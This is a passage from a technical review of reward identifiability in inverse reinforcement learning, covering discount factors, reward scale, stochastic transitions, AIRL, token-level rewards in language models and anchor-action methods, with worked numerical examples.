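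In general, the reward carried into the new environment is wrong by the old value function minus the new one, multiplied by (γ/γ′ − 1). The error is harmless if every state's value has changed by the same amount, but then the old value function would have worked too. Correcting γ afterwards without refitting q doesn't help. With the rewards from the first row and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent on the original line goes right from state 2 with probability 0.83 instead of 0.64.

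Even a small error in γ can matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that most standard models of behaviour are sensitive to a wrong discount factor, but only in the strict sense that the learned reward may not have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. It presumes that a nearly correct γ would still give similar policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, finds that a small error in γ doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about wrong assumptions in general.

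The formula for q′ shows how this can happen with state-only rewards. If the true γ is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, the inferred reward includes an error of about 0.0102 times the value function. Values can be 100 times as large as rewards when γ is 0.99, so the error can be as large as the reward.

If the reward can depend on the next state, the error from using the wrong discount factor γ′ has no upper bound. A shaping term γ′Φ(y) − Φ(x) doesn't affect behaviour under γ′. Under the true γ, it differs from a harmless shaping term by (γ′ − γ)Φ(y), and Φ can be arbitrarily large.

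### Why cross-validation seemed to find the discount factor

Uchibe and Doya's pendulum experiment appears to contradict all this. The true discount factor was about 0.94. *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* reports that, of nine values tried from 0.63 to 1, 0.94 gave the lowest cross-validation error for every method.

With exact log ratios, 0.63 and 0.94 fit equally well, even on held-out transitions, so this minimum must have come from the basis functions or the penalties.

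The choice of basis functions can make one γ fit better than another if the reward's basis functions can't represent V, because q′ contains a multiple of V. But the patent uses the same bell-shaped formula for the basis functions of both the reward and V. If their centres and widths were the same too, the basis could represent q′ and V′ whenever it could represent q and V, and only the penalties could have made one γ fit better. Assuming a lower γ makes the weights of V larger and adds a multiple of V to the reward. Both changes usually increase the penalties, which then distort the fit more.

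This worked on the pendulum, probably because the true costs were simple functions such as 1 − cos θ, but it may not work elsewhere. On the three-state line, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards is 2.70 if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5, 1.10 at the true value of 0.9, and 0.92 at 0.99. A penalty on variation in the reward would therefore favour 0.99 over the true value.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used cross-validation to choose γ and got a different answer. They adapted two inverse methods to four grid tasks with a true γ of 0.99, and scored each candidate by the number of states where the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. Lower discount factors gave better imitation. They argue that a lower γ allows fewer distinct optimal policies, which leaves less room to overfit when expert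 data are scarce. All the candidates were below 0.99, so the procedure couldn't have chosen a higher value. The selected γ may be reasonable for imitating the expert, but it is not an estimate of how much the expert discounts the future, and the reward fitted with it may contain a large value-function term.

Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord that certain restrictions on rewards identify γ, provided that the agent's beliefs about transitions are correct. For example, suppose the observer knows that two states have the same reward but different values. If the observer assumes a discount factor of γ′, the fitted rewards of the two states differ by (γ/γ′ − 1) times the difference in their values, so they are equal only if γ′ = γ.

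### Two agents with different discount factors

Another way to separate reward from value is to observe two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove a theorem for agents that choose actions and receive a bonus for randomness. It assumes that the observer knows both policies, both discount factors, the transition probabilities and the weight on randomness, and that the pair of decision problems is *value-distinguishing*. Under these assumptions, either no reward fits both agents or the reward is unique up to a constant. The reward may depend on the action as well as the state.

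For two agents in the same environment, the value-distinguishing condition concerns pairs of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

w₁(x) − γ₁E[w₁(y) | x, a] = w₂(x) − γ₂E[w₂(y) | x, a]

for every state x and action a. The condition requires at least one function in any such pair to be constant. The left side is a change to the reward that doesn't affect the agent with discount factor γ₁, and the right side is one that doesn't affect the other agent. So the condition excludes any change, other than a constant, that would leave both agents' behaviour the same.

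In the linearly solvable model, we can check this from the class count alone. The agent chooses the next state directly, so the equation becomes w₁(x) − w₂(x) = γ₁w₁(y) − γ₂w₂(y) for every possible transition. If all states are linked, both sides equal the same number k everywhere, by the argument behind the decomposability condition. Then w₁ − w₂ = k and γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ = k, so w₁ must be constant if the discount factors differ.

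The condition fails on the ring of four states where the agent must step left or right. Adding 1 to the reward of the even states doesn't change the agent's behaviour at any discount factor, because its choices don't affect when it is on an even state. In their abstract, Cao and colleagues require only two distinct discount factors, but the ring shows that the theorem needs its extra condition. They also prove that any two distinct discount factors are enough in a one-dimensional problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards.

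A test of the theorem used exact policies in a random environment with ten states and five actions. A reward fitted to one policy, with γ = 0.95, reproduced that policy almost perfectly but didn't match the true reward. Adding the optimal policy for γ = 0.25 recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about a tenth as large.

Outside a simulation, the observer rarely knows either discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive-care doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. The paper shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits all the experts or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may still be wrong.

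Yao and colleagues also estimate the discount factors with the reward. Simply adding them to the search can fail because one standard method then sometimes gives several experts the same discount factor. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors fitted. Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that experts with different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors, a stronger claim than Yao and colleagues make.

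Recovering γ in the three-state line requires precise estimates. Suppose a second agent has the same state rewards but a γ of 0.5, so that from state 2 it goes right 47% of the time instead of 64%. Each agent's log ratios determine the gaps in γV and in ln G without any assumption about γ. Requiring the two agents to have the same reward differences then gives two equations, whose only solution is a γ of 0.9 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. But the second agent's gap in γV between states 2 and 3 is 0.429, and overestimating it by 0.01 changes the solution to about 0.96 and 0.55.

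### The scale of the reward

Multiplying the identity by β gives

ln [π(y|x) / b(y|x)] = βq(x) + γβV(y) − βV(x)

so the data determine only βq and βV. An agent with rewards twice as large and β half as large behaves identically. Many authors simply set the scale to 1, as Kang and the patent do.

Not knowing β is often harmless. The Bellman equation multiplied by β also contains only βq and βV, so an observer can predict behaviour in a new environment by treating βq as the reward of an agent with β = 1. This assumes that the control cost has the same weight relative to reward in both environments. If that weight halved on the three-state line, the agent would go right from state 2 with probability 0.81 instead of 0.64, and an observer who didn't know about the change would conclude that the rewards had doubled.

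The KL penalty for an action can also change when it shouldn't. Suppose the baseline's next state is Gaussian with variance σ², and a motor shifts its mean by m. The KL divergence is m²/(2σ²), so doubling the noise variance halves the penalty for the same push. A real motor would probably use as much energy as before. To keep the penalty constant, the observer has to halve β, and so use half the recovered βq in the new environment.

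The observer also needs β to combine the recovered reward with an amount in other units, such as a road toll. The observer could calculate β from the true reward difference between any two states with different rewards. The scale doesn't matter for an agent with no control cost and no other rewards, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy.

### The constant and tasks that end

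Adding a constant C to every state reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that continues forever, because every policy gains the same amount. The patent therefore shifts the fitted costs so that the lowest is zero, which is the same as setting the highest reward to zero.

The constant C matters if the agent can influence when a task ends. Over an episode of T steps, it adds C(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the discounted total, so a positive C favors longer episodes and a negative C favors shorter ones.

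Suppose we add a door to state 2 of the original line. An agent that goes through it leaves for good and receives no further reward. The baseline there now goes left, stays, goes right or leaves with equal probability. The three sets of rewards below differ only by a constant, so without the door they predict the same behaviour.

| Choice of constant | State rewards | Probability of leaving from state 2 |
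|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −0.548, −0.154, 0.552 | 13% |
| Lowest reward set to zero | 0, 0.394, 1.100 | 0.2% |
| Highest reward set to zero | −1.100, −0.706, 0 | 62% |

A controller for a balancing robot could have the same problem. If an episode ends when the robot falls and rewards are never positive, the controller may learn to make the robot fall quickly to avoid further negative rewards.

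If the number of steps is fixed, adding a constant to the reward again has no effect on the agent's choices, because the agent collects it the same number of times whatever it does. For agents with a deadline, Cao and colleagues therefore recover the reward only up to a constant, even though the observer knows the payoff at the end.

When the original recordings include endings that the agent could influence, they can reveal the constant. If an ending has a value of zero, L(x,y) − L(x,end) equals γV(y), which gives the value of y itself and not just its difference from another state's value. For this, the observer must keep the final transitions in both lists, and the baseline must sometimes end the task too. (It doesn't help with γ, since rescaling the value function leaves the zero at zero.)

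In the patent's pole-balancing task, a trial ended when the subject had held the pole upright for three seconds or when 40 seconds had passed, so ending early meant success. The patent mentions that similar identities exist for tasks that end, but its regression has no term for the ending, so the constant in the fitted costs is only a convention.

The observer can carry a reward from a continuing task into one that can end by treating "finished" as a state that the agent never leaves. Adding the same constant to the reward for every state, including "finished", changes nothing. But the observer needs to know how the reward for being finished compares with the rewards for the other states, and recordings in which the task never ended contain no information about that.

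## Agents that choose actions in environments with chance

So far, the agent has picked the probabilities of its next state directly. Most agents can only pick an action, such as pressing a button, and the next state depends partly on chance. In that case, the log ratio of state transitions no longer exactly equals q(x) + γV(y) − V(x), and an observer who fits that formula anyway will usually underestimate the value differences.

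### How chance blurs the ratio

Let P(y|x,a) be the probability that action a leads from x to y. Let π(a|x) and b(a|x) be the probabilities that the agent and the baseline choose a. Suppose the agent pays the KL penalty for departing from the baseline's action probabilities. The derivation from the first section works as before, except that the agent can't know which state will follow, so the next state's value enters as an average:

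A(x,a) = (1/β) ln [π(a|x) / b(a|x)] = q(x) + γE[V(y) | x, a] − V(x)

A(x,a) is the advantage of action a. An observer who records only states sees the total over actions, π(y|x) = Σ_a π(a|x) P(y|x,a), and the same for the baseline. Substituting π(a|x) = b(a|x) exp(βA(x,a)) and dividing gives

π(y|x) / b(y|x) = Σ_a b(a|x,y) exp(βA(x,a))

where b(a|x,y) = b(a|x) P(y|x,a) / b(y|x) is the probability that the baseline had chosen a, given that it moved from x to y. The transition ratio is therefore an average of exponentiated advantages over the actions that could have led to y.

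If only one action can lead from x to y, the average has a single term and L(x,y) equals that action's advantage. But the advantage contains the expected value of the next state, not V(y). If an action leads with equal probability to two states that no other action reaches, both states get the same log ratio, even if their values differ. The original identity holds exactly if every action has only one possible next state.

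Suppose an agent moves between a warm room, with a value of 1, and a cold room, with a value of 0. Each room has a warm button and a cold button, and pressing a button leads to the room it names with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and let the baseline press the buttons equally often.

- The expected next value is 0.8 for the warm button and 0.2 for the cold one, so their advantages differ by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The agent presses the warm button 63.2% of the time.
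- It ends up in the warm room with probability 0.8 × 0.632 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.579, against 0.5 under the baseline.
- The log ratios are ln(0.579/0.5) = 0.147 for the warm room and ln(0.421/0.5) = −0.172 for the cold one.

These differ by 0.319, whereas the identity requires 0.9. An observer who uses the identity therefore infers a value gap of 0.319/0.9, or 0.35, instead of 1. Chance shrinks the inferred gap in two ways. The agent has a weaker preference between the buttons because they are unreliable, and the next room only partly reveals which button it pressed. For small gaps, each effect multiplies the difference by about 0.6.

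The observer also underestimates the size of the state rewards, inferring 0.182 and −0.172 when the true values are 0.514 and −0.486. The consistency checks still pass because the ratios for transitions out of the two rooms are identical. If an engineer then makes the buttons fully reliable, the agent goes to the warm room 71% of the time, but the observer still predicts 58% because it assumed that this rate was entirely the agent's choice.

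If the buttons are reliable in only one room and the value gap is still 1, the ratios for transitions out of that room imply the correct gap. The ratios for transitions out of the other room imply a gap of 0.35. The checks then fail, even though the reward depends only on the state.

An agent that chooses its own transition probabilities also values gambles differently. Suppose the baseline gives a 1% chance of reaching a next state worth 10, the alternative is worth nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. To an agent that can't influence the draw, this gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the linearly solvable model it is worth ln(0.01 × exp(9) + 0.99) = 4.41, because the agent can accept a penalty to improve its chances. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) warns about the same problem in maximum-entropy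 methods, which can produce risk-seeking behaviour when they ignore how unlikely some transitions are.

Dvijotham and Todorov anticipated the objection that ordinary decision problems don't fit their model. To apply OptV to one, they choose a state cost and a baseline so that each action's next-state distribution has the same cost in their model as in the original problem. This gives a solvable linear system if the number of actions equals the number of possible next states. But the agent in the approximating model can still choose distributions that no action produces, such as one that reaches the warm room 95% of the time, and they offer no guarantee about the result.

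The method worked well in a grid world where moves succeeded with probability 0.9, but the expert there always took the best action. On a square with eight neighbours, the log ratio for the best neighbour therefore exceeds the log ratios for the others by ln 63, or about 4.1, however much better that neighbour is. The ratios show which neighbour the agent prefers but not the size of the value gap, so the good result is weak evidence that chance does not harm the method.

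Chance matters much less in continuous problems where the motor and the noise act on the same parts of the state and the control cost is quadratic. Over a short time step, tilting a bell-shaped distribution towards valuable states mostly shifts its mean, which the motor can do.

### Using action probabilities instead

An observer who has recorded the actions can avoid the blurring by using the log ratio of action probabilities, which equals the advantage exactly. In the two rooms, the action log ratios differ by 0.54, and dividing by 0.9 × 0.6 gives the correct value gap of 1.

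However, the observer needs to know P. If they wrongly believe that the buttons work 90% of the time, they divide by 0.9 × 0.8 and infer a gap of 0.75. Someone who knows P but hasn't recorded the actions can sometimes infer the action probabilities from the state transitions. Here, the probability of pressing the warm button is (0.579 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.632. This requires the actions in each state to have linearly independent next-state distributions, and it magnifies sampling errors when those distributions are similar.

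Putting the value of the recorded next state into the regression, instead of modeling P, biases the fit toward a V that is too flat. The recorded value is right on average, but Kang shows that squaring the residual adds an extra term to the expected error, γ² times the variance of V(y) given x and a. This term is smaller when V is flatter, and it doesn't shrink with more data. In the two rooms, least squares on the agent's transitions gives a value gap of 0.34 even if the observer has the exact action ratios, which is no better than using the blurred ones. Two independent next states for each state and action would remove the bias, but Kang notes that recorded data never include them. With few states, the observer can instead estimate P by counting transitions and average V over that estimate.

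### The adversarial discriminator

The adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, known as AIRL, puts the split into a classifier, called a *discriminator*. It receives a transition and outputs the probability that the transition came from the expert:

D(x,a,y) = exp f(x,a,y) / [exp f(x,a,y) + π_L(a|x)]

f(x,a,y) = g(x) + γh(y) − h(x)

Here π_L is the learner's policy, g should become the reward, and h should become the value function. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the learner, whose reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f − ln π_L(a|x). Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every transition. This requires f = ln π_E(a|x), the log of the expert's action probability.

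With β = 1 and a uniform baseline over actions, this log probability is the advantage. If transitions are deterministic, the advantage equals r(x) + γV(y) − V(x), which has the same form as f. If all states are also linked, then g equals the reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant, by the lemma behind the decomposability theorems.

When the environment involves chance, the target depends on the action, but f depends on where the action happened to lead. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. But the discriminator has to output ½ on each transition, so f must match the target every time, not just on average. In the two rooms, f would have to be −0.46 after the warm button and −1.00 after the cold one, whichever room came next. It can't do this because it depends only on the rooms.

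Suppose the learner already matches the expert there. In the best discriminator of this form, g and h each differ by about 0.35 between the rooms. A learner trained on that f would press the warm button 55% of the time instead of 63%, so training would not converge to the expert's policy.

Letting g depend on the action makes a perfect fit possible, but the fit no longer separates the reward from the shaping terms. In the two-room example, f can equal ln π_E(a|x) for both possible next rooms only if h is the same in both. All of the log probability, including its value terms, is then in g.

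Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on environments with 16 states, four actions and random transition matrices, where the true reward was 1 in a single state. With a state-only g, the learned reward matched the true one in their plot. This is encouraging because their theorem covers only deterministic transitions. But locating one rewarding state is easier than measuring several rewards accurately. Even the blurred estimates in the two-room example correctly favour the warm room.

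Kang's 2026 analysis lists four restrictions that AIRL's recovery result needs, and argues that dropping any of them brings the ambiguity back.

- **The reward depends only on the state,** and so do g and h. Otherwise, g can absorb any shaping term.
- **Transitions are deterministic.** Otherwise, f usually can't match the advantage, and matching it on average may still leave several rewards.
- **The states are linked and covered.** Every state must occur both as a starting state and as a next state.
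- **Training reaches the exact solution.** The learner must match the expert, and the discriminator must be able to represent the optimum. Before that, its output describes the current contest between the two.

Kang also points out that AIRL's solution contains no new information about the expert. Even in the best case, adversarial training yields only ln π_E(a|x), which an observer could estimate by modelling the expert's choices directly. The four restrictions, not the adversarial training, turn this log-probability into a reward.

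Zhan and colleagues handle chance by replacing h(y) with its average under a learned transition model. Their method trains an ensemble of Gaussian transition models alongside the policy and uses them to generate extra training data. They report better performance than existing methods on simulated robots with random transitions, and competitive performance without randomness. In the two-room example, an accurate model would allow a perfect fit with a value gap of 1.

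Kang observes that this repair makes an exact fit possible but not unique. Zhan and colleagues also let the reward depend on the action, so every shaped version of it fits equally well. Their scores, which measure the learner's performance, can't distinguish these versions.

### The condition that replaces linked states

When transitions involve chance, linked states are not enough to determine a state-only reward. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when constant functions of the state are the only ones whose average over next states, from every current state, does not depend on the action. Kang calls this a completeness condition on the transition kernel, the set of probabilities P(y|x,a).

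An observer can check the condition by computing the rank of a matrix with one column per state. For each state, the observer picks one action and subtracts its next-state distribution from that of each other action, and each difference becomes a row. With n states, the condition holds if the rank is n − 1. If the rank is lower, n minus the rank is the number of free constants, including the usual one. When transitions are deterministic, each nonzero row contains a 1 and a −1 in the columns of two states with a common predecessor, so n minus the rank equals the number of classes.

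For example, suppose we add a mild room to the original two, and every room now has two buttons. One leads to the mild room, and the other tosses a fair coin between warm and cold. Every room links all three, but the rows are all multiples of (0.5, −1, 0.5), so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. Adding 1 to the reward of the warm room and subtracting 1 from that of the cold room doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because it can only reach either room by a coin toss that is equally likely to lead to the other. Its choices show how it values the coin toss relative to the mild room, but not whether it prefers the warm room or the cold one.

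The rank condition of Zhang and colleagues also fails to detect this problem. If just one of the rooms had a third button that reliably led to the warm room, the correct rank would rise to 2, which would settle the question.

As with rare links, an environment can satisfy the condition and still provide little information about the value gap. If the buttons in the original two rooms worked only 55% of the time, the advantages would differ by 0.09 for each unit of the value gap. An error of 0.05 in the difference between the action log ratios would become an error of 0.56 in the value gap, compared with 0.09 when the buttons work 80% of the time.

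### Language models

When a language model writes text, the environment adds no randomness. The state is the text so far, and each action appends a *token* (a word or part of a word) to produce the next state. The model samples tokens at random, but that randomness comes from its policy. An observer with access to both a tuned model and the reference model it started from can calculate the log ratio exactly, without training a classifier.

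Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what this ratio contains for models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked. They treat the tuned model as optimal for some token reward r(x,a), with a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. Without discounting, and in the notation used here,

(1/β) ln [π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] = r(x,a) + V(y) − V(x)

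where y is the text x with a appended. The equation is exact if the tuned model really is optimal, but the split is as ambiguous as it can be. Only one text comes immediately before "The cat sat", namely "The cat". The successor sets of different texts therefore never overlap, and only siblings, which differ in their last token, are linked.

Even a state-only reward then leaves one free number per unfinished text, or *prefix*. For example, adding 1 to the reward of every one-token continuation of "The cat" and subtracting 1 from the reward of "The cat" changes nothing, because the model can't reach a continuation without passing through that prefix. By repeating such changes down the tree, an observer could give every unfinished text any reward, as long as they adjust the rewards of the finished texts to match.

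A stop token could determine these numbers if finished texts had a known value, as the door did on the three-state line. But people usually score the finished text, so the observer doesn't know its value and wants to find it.

A more useful assumption is that only finished texts are rewarded. As *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes, there is then no immediate reward before the end. Each token's log ratio becomes just a difference in value, V(y) − V(x), and summing these over a response gives the response's score minus V(prompt). V(prompt) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when an observer compares them, and the observer can compare their scores without separating reward from value. DPO's training objective relies on this cancellation.

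This also affects how to read pictures of token rewards. In a summary of a post about a job offer, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The altered tokens stood out in the log ratios. If only the finished summary earns a reward, the ratios help locate errors by showing where its expected score fell, but they are not separate rewards for writing those tokens. Rafailov and colleagues present the result as qualitative.

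Some researchers try to get the reward from *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an "endogenous reward", computed by treating the logits as a Q-function and subtracting the value of the text with the new token added. The proof assumes near-optimal training data and deterministic transitions. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same number to all the logits at one prefix changes the reward without changing the token probabilities. Ordinary training on token probabilities therefore doesn't determine this free number.

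Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Their reward for each token is the log ratio of its probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training, so it measures what the second half of training added. Further training with this reward improved four models on instruction-following tests. They leave the value terms in the reward because these cancel over a full response. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that they separated the reward from the value terms.

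They also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. This proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the equivalence with fine-tuning does not. It also sets the penalty's gradient to zero at the target reward. The target is then the reward with the smallest penalty, whatever the demonstrations contain, so the bound does not guarantee finding the expert's goals.

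Much of the 2026 work uses these ratios for *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities at each token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) treats the difference between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities as a token-level advantage. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that matching the teacher is equivalent to maximising the reward ln π_T − ln π_ref with a KL penalty towards π_ref. Here π_T is the teacher, and π_ref can be any model that gives every token a positive probability. Changing π_ref changes the reward but not the best student, so successful distillation is not evidence for one of these rewards over another.

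The value terms start to matter when researchers multiply the log ratio by a number above 1 to push the student beyond the teacher. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reference model chooses uniformly between two options for each. After the first option for the first token, the finished responses score 2 or 0, and after the second, both score 1.434. With β = 1, the two first-token options have the same value, so the teacher also chooses each half the time and its log ratio there is zero. If the scores double, an optimal model chooses the first option 61% of the time. Doubling the token log ratios instead leaves that probability at 50%, because doubling the scores doesn't exactly double the values.

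Token ratios can also be noisy. *REOPD* (2026) warns that using one multiplier for every token can amplify extreme peaks, and *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) says that token-level rewards often have high variance and overfit in multi-turn conversations. In *Se-DPO* (2026), the ranking of tokens by reward size moved closer to the final ranking during training, but the top 20% of tokens still overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. Someone who reads rewards from one checkpoint may therefore highlight different words from someone who uses a later one.

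*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares two separately developed models, Llama and Gemma, by treating the difference in their log probabilities as a relative reward. Very rare tokens distort the comparison. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other has a log ratio of 6.9, while a token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 has a log ratio of only 1.6. The paper therefore multiplies each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This gives a more sensible list of the tokens that differ most, but the weighted values no longer satisfy the identity, so an observer should use the weights only for display.

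Training a separate reward model doesn't automatically isolate the reward either. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) trains one on preference data and proves that its logits equal the optimal Q-function up to a shift that depends only on the prefix. The logits can therefore rank the next tokens, but a Q-function combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows.

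## Rewards that depend on actions or transitions

Some rewards depend on the agent's actions as well as its state. For example, a company pays to enter a market, and a driver pays for the fuel used on a detour. Including such costs makes the model more realistic, but it gives up the assumption that reward depends only on state, which made it possible to separate reward from the shaping terms. Behaviour in one environment then leaves the whole value function undetermined, so the observer needs outside knowledge to choose a reward.

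### One reward for every value function

The earlier result for transition rewards has a counterpart for agents that choose actions, which Cao and colleagues prove. If the observer knows γ, β, the transition probabilities and a policy that gives every available action a positive probability, the one reward that goes with a value function V is

r(x,a) = A(x,a) + V(x) − γE[V(y) | x, a]

where A(x,a) is the log ratio of action probabilities.

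It follows that two rewards explain the same behaviour if and only if they differ by Φ(x) − γE[Φ(y) | x, a] for some function Φ. This result appeared first in economics, and Kang traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), which studied agents that always take the best option but whose payoffs include random shocks that the observer can't see. If the shocks have a standard form, these agents choose with the same probabilities as agents that receive a bonus for randomness, so the reward is ambiguous in the same way in both fields.

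In the two-room example, where each button works 80% of the time, the true reward is 1 higher in the warm room. A reward of 0.54 for pressing the warm button and 0 for pressing the cold one, in either room, explains the behaviour equally well. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour if the buttons' wiring were swapped, because the first depends on the room and the second on which button is pressed.

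Setting V to zero makes the reward equal to the log ratio. If the control cost stays the same, a value of zero everywhere still solves the Bellman equation in any environment that offers the same actions. An agent with this reward therefore keeps its old action probabilities there, so the reward can't predict any change in behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related equivalence for tasks with a deadline. If the candidate rewards are scaled log probabilities from some class of policies, fitting a reward with a standard inverse method is the same problem as copying the observed behaviour by using maximum likelihood to fit a policy from that class.

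Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extend the identifiability results from finite tables to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The data do not constrain the reward wherever the agent never goes, and in a continuous space this includes any set of states and actions that has probability zero. For rewards that are linear in known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. But they measure this error using the curvature of the loss, which is zero in any direction that leaves behaviour unchanged, so the bound does not limit errors caused by shaping.

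The reward has even more freedom if it may also depend on the next state. Cao and colleagues note that an agent acts before the next state is determined, so only the average reward over next states affects its choice. In the two rooms, suppose we add 1 to the reward when the warm button works and subtract 4 when it fails. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so behaviour stays the same. If an engineer then makes the buttons fully reliable, the altered reward for pressing the warm button is too high by 1.

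### Knowing the reward of one action

Knowing V in every state is enough to determine the reward. One way to determine V is to find an anchor in each state, meaning an action or transition whose reward the observer already knows.

For log ratios, suppose the transition from x to a particular state z(x) earns a known reward g(x). The identity for that transition is L(x,z(x)) = g(x) + γV(z(x)) − V(x), which rearranges to

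V(x) = g(x) − L(x,z(x)) + γV(z(x))

This is one linear equation per state, with only V unknown. If two functions solved all the equations, their difference d would satisfy d(x) = γd(z(x)). The largest absolute value of d would be at most γ times itself, so d must be zero and the solution is unique. By repeated substitution, V(x) is the discounted sum of g − L along the path that takes the anchor transition at every step. Once V is known, the reward of every other transition is L(x,y) − γV(y) + V(x).

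If the agent chooses actions and chance affects the outcome, A replaces L, and the expected value after the anchor action replaces V(z(x)). Kang proves this version, with the anchor's reward set to zero. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) solves it with neural networks. The method estimates the policy, then the Q-function of the anchor action, and then the rewards of the other actions. It does not require deterministic transitions or a state-only reward. Geng, Nassif and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reward exactly if the policy, the transition probabilities and g are correct.

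The agent's true reward for the anchor action must be g(x). Geng and colleagues suggest using doing nothing as the anchor action, because a firm that stays out of a market normally earns nothing there. The agent must also take the anchor action often enough, since their method learns its Q-function only from those steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports that Deep PQR became less accurate in its experiments when anchor actions were rare or there were many possible actions.

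### A wrong anchor on the three-state line

Doing nothing looks like a natural anchor on the three-state line too. Suppose an observer assumes that staying put earns 0 in every state. Each anchor transition leads back to its own state, so the equation reduces to V(x) = −L(x,x)/(1 − γ):

- V(1) = 0.548/0.1 = 5.48
- V(2) = 0.254/0.1 = 2.54
- V(3) = −0.352/0.1 = −3.52

The true values are 0, 1 and 2, so the observer has the order backwards. The fit is still perfect because the rewards for moving account for the difference.

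| From | To | True reward | Reward if staying earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.548 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.548 | 3.549 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.154 | −3.549 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.154 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.154 | 6.351 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.552 | −6.351 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.552 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is γ/(1 − γ), or 9, times the difference between the true rewards of the two states. Under the true reward, an agent that moves to a better state and stays there collects that difference at every later step. The anchored reward gives the whole discounted total when the agent moves. State 1 then has the highest value because an agent there has yet to collect the rewards for both moves.

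The anchor is wrong because staying earns different amounts in different states. If the observer uses the true staying rewards as g, the same equation gives values of 0, 1 and 2, with no unknown constant. An error in g that is the same in every state is harmless in a task that continues forever. But an error in one state's staying reward changes that state's value by 1/(1 − γ) times the error, a factor of 10 here and 100 if γ is 0.99.

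Some changes to the environment don't expose the mistake. If we remove the option of staying in state 2, so that the baseline goes left or right with equal probability, either reward gives a probability of 0.85 that the agent goes right. This is because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, which is still computed from the states the agent actually visits.

The mistake matters when rewards are attached to buttons, as they are with an anchor action. Suppose the left and right buttons in state 2 are swapped again, with the control cost unchanged. An agent with the true reward learns the new buttons and still goes to state 3 with probability 0.636 and to state 1 with probability 0.105. Under the anchored reward, the right button in state 2 still gives a reward of 6.351, but it now leads to state 1, where the right button gives 3.549 for returning to state 2. The observer therefore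 predicts that the agent will go from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.995 and keep moving back and forth between them.

### Knowing an average reward

Often no single action has a known reward. The observer can then fix a weighted average of the rewards, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does. The weights form an *anchor policy* μ:

Σ_a μ(a|x) r(x,a) = g(x)

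Averaging the theorem's formula over μ again gives one linear equation for V per state, and the same argument shows that the solution is unique. An anchor action is the special case in which μ always picks that action.

A common choice is to make μ uniform and set g to zero, so that the rewards for the actions in each state add up to zero. This holds only if an agent choosing actions at random would earn zero reward on average in every state. It's false on the three-state line, where it gives states 1, 2 and 3 values of 1.59, 1.72 and 1.59. States 1 and 3 get the same value even though the agent clearly heads for state 3. After the buttons are swapped, the observer predicts that the agent will keep pressing each button as often as before, and so go from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.636.

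An anchor policy is more useful when somebody has measured its reward. For medical decisions, the paper suggests using historical outcomes to set rewards relative to standard care. If separate records give the average outcome in each state for people who follow the same policy as the agent, μ can be the agent's own policy and g the average outcome. In a test with 20 actions, adding a sample of outcomes recovered rewards more accurately than anchor-action methods that used only the behaviour. The recorded outcome must be what the agent cares about. If a doctor cares about a patient's comfort as well as survival, records of survival alone would give the wrong anchor.

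### Zeros that turned out to be wrong

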